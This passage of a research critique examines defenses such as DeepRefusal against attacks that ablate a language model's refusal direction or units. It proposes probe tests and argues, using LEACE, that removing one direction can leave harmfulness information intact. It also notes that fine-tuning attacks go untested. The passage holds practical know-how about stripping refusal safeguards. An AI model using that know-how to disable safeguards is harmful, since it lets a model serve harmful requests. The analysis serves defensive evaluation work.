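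A simple test would be to remove the direction or units and give the model equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If it refuses 99.8 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones, its replies carry about 0.92 bits about whether a request is harmful, so the remaining activations must hold at least that much. If it refuses 99.8 percent of both, its replies carry none. Ying and colleagues report refusal phrases and general abilities for harmless requests, but apparently only for models with all units intact. Xie and colleagues measure over-refusal without removing the direction.

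Separating the first two possibilities would require new probes. A researcher could remove the refusal direction from both the original and the trained model and train probes to detect harmfulness in what remains. If the probes do equally well on both, the information was probably already there before training, and training changed only how the model uses it.

There is some reason to expect this for DeepRefusal. The direction it removes is the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests at one layer and position. Removing it there makes the two averages equal, so by the theorem in *LEACE*, no linear predictor that uses only that vector can beat a constant guess about which of those requests are harmful. But the averages at other layers and positions generally differ along other directions too. Removing the same direction everywhere can therefore leave information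 that even a linear predictor could use, and training could teach later layers to use it.

The tests also leave out attackers who retrain the model. Xie and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks from the scope of their paper, and Ying and colleagues consider only attacks that set units to zero. Anyone who can remove a direction or a unit from a model has access to its weights, and so can usually fine-tune it too.
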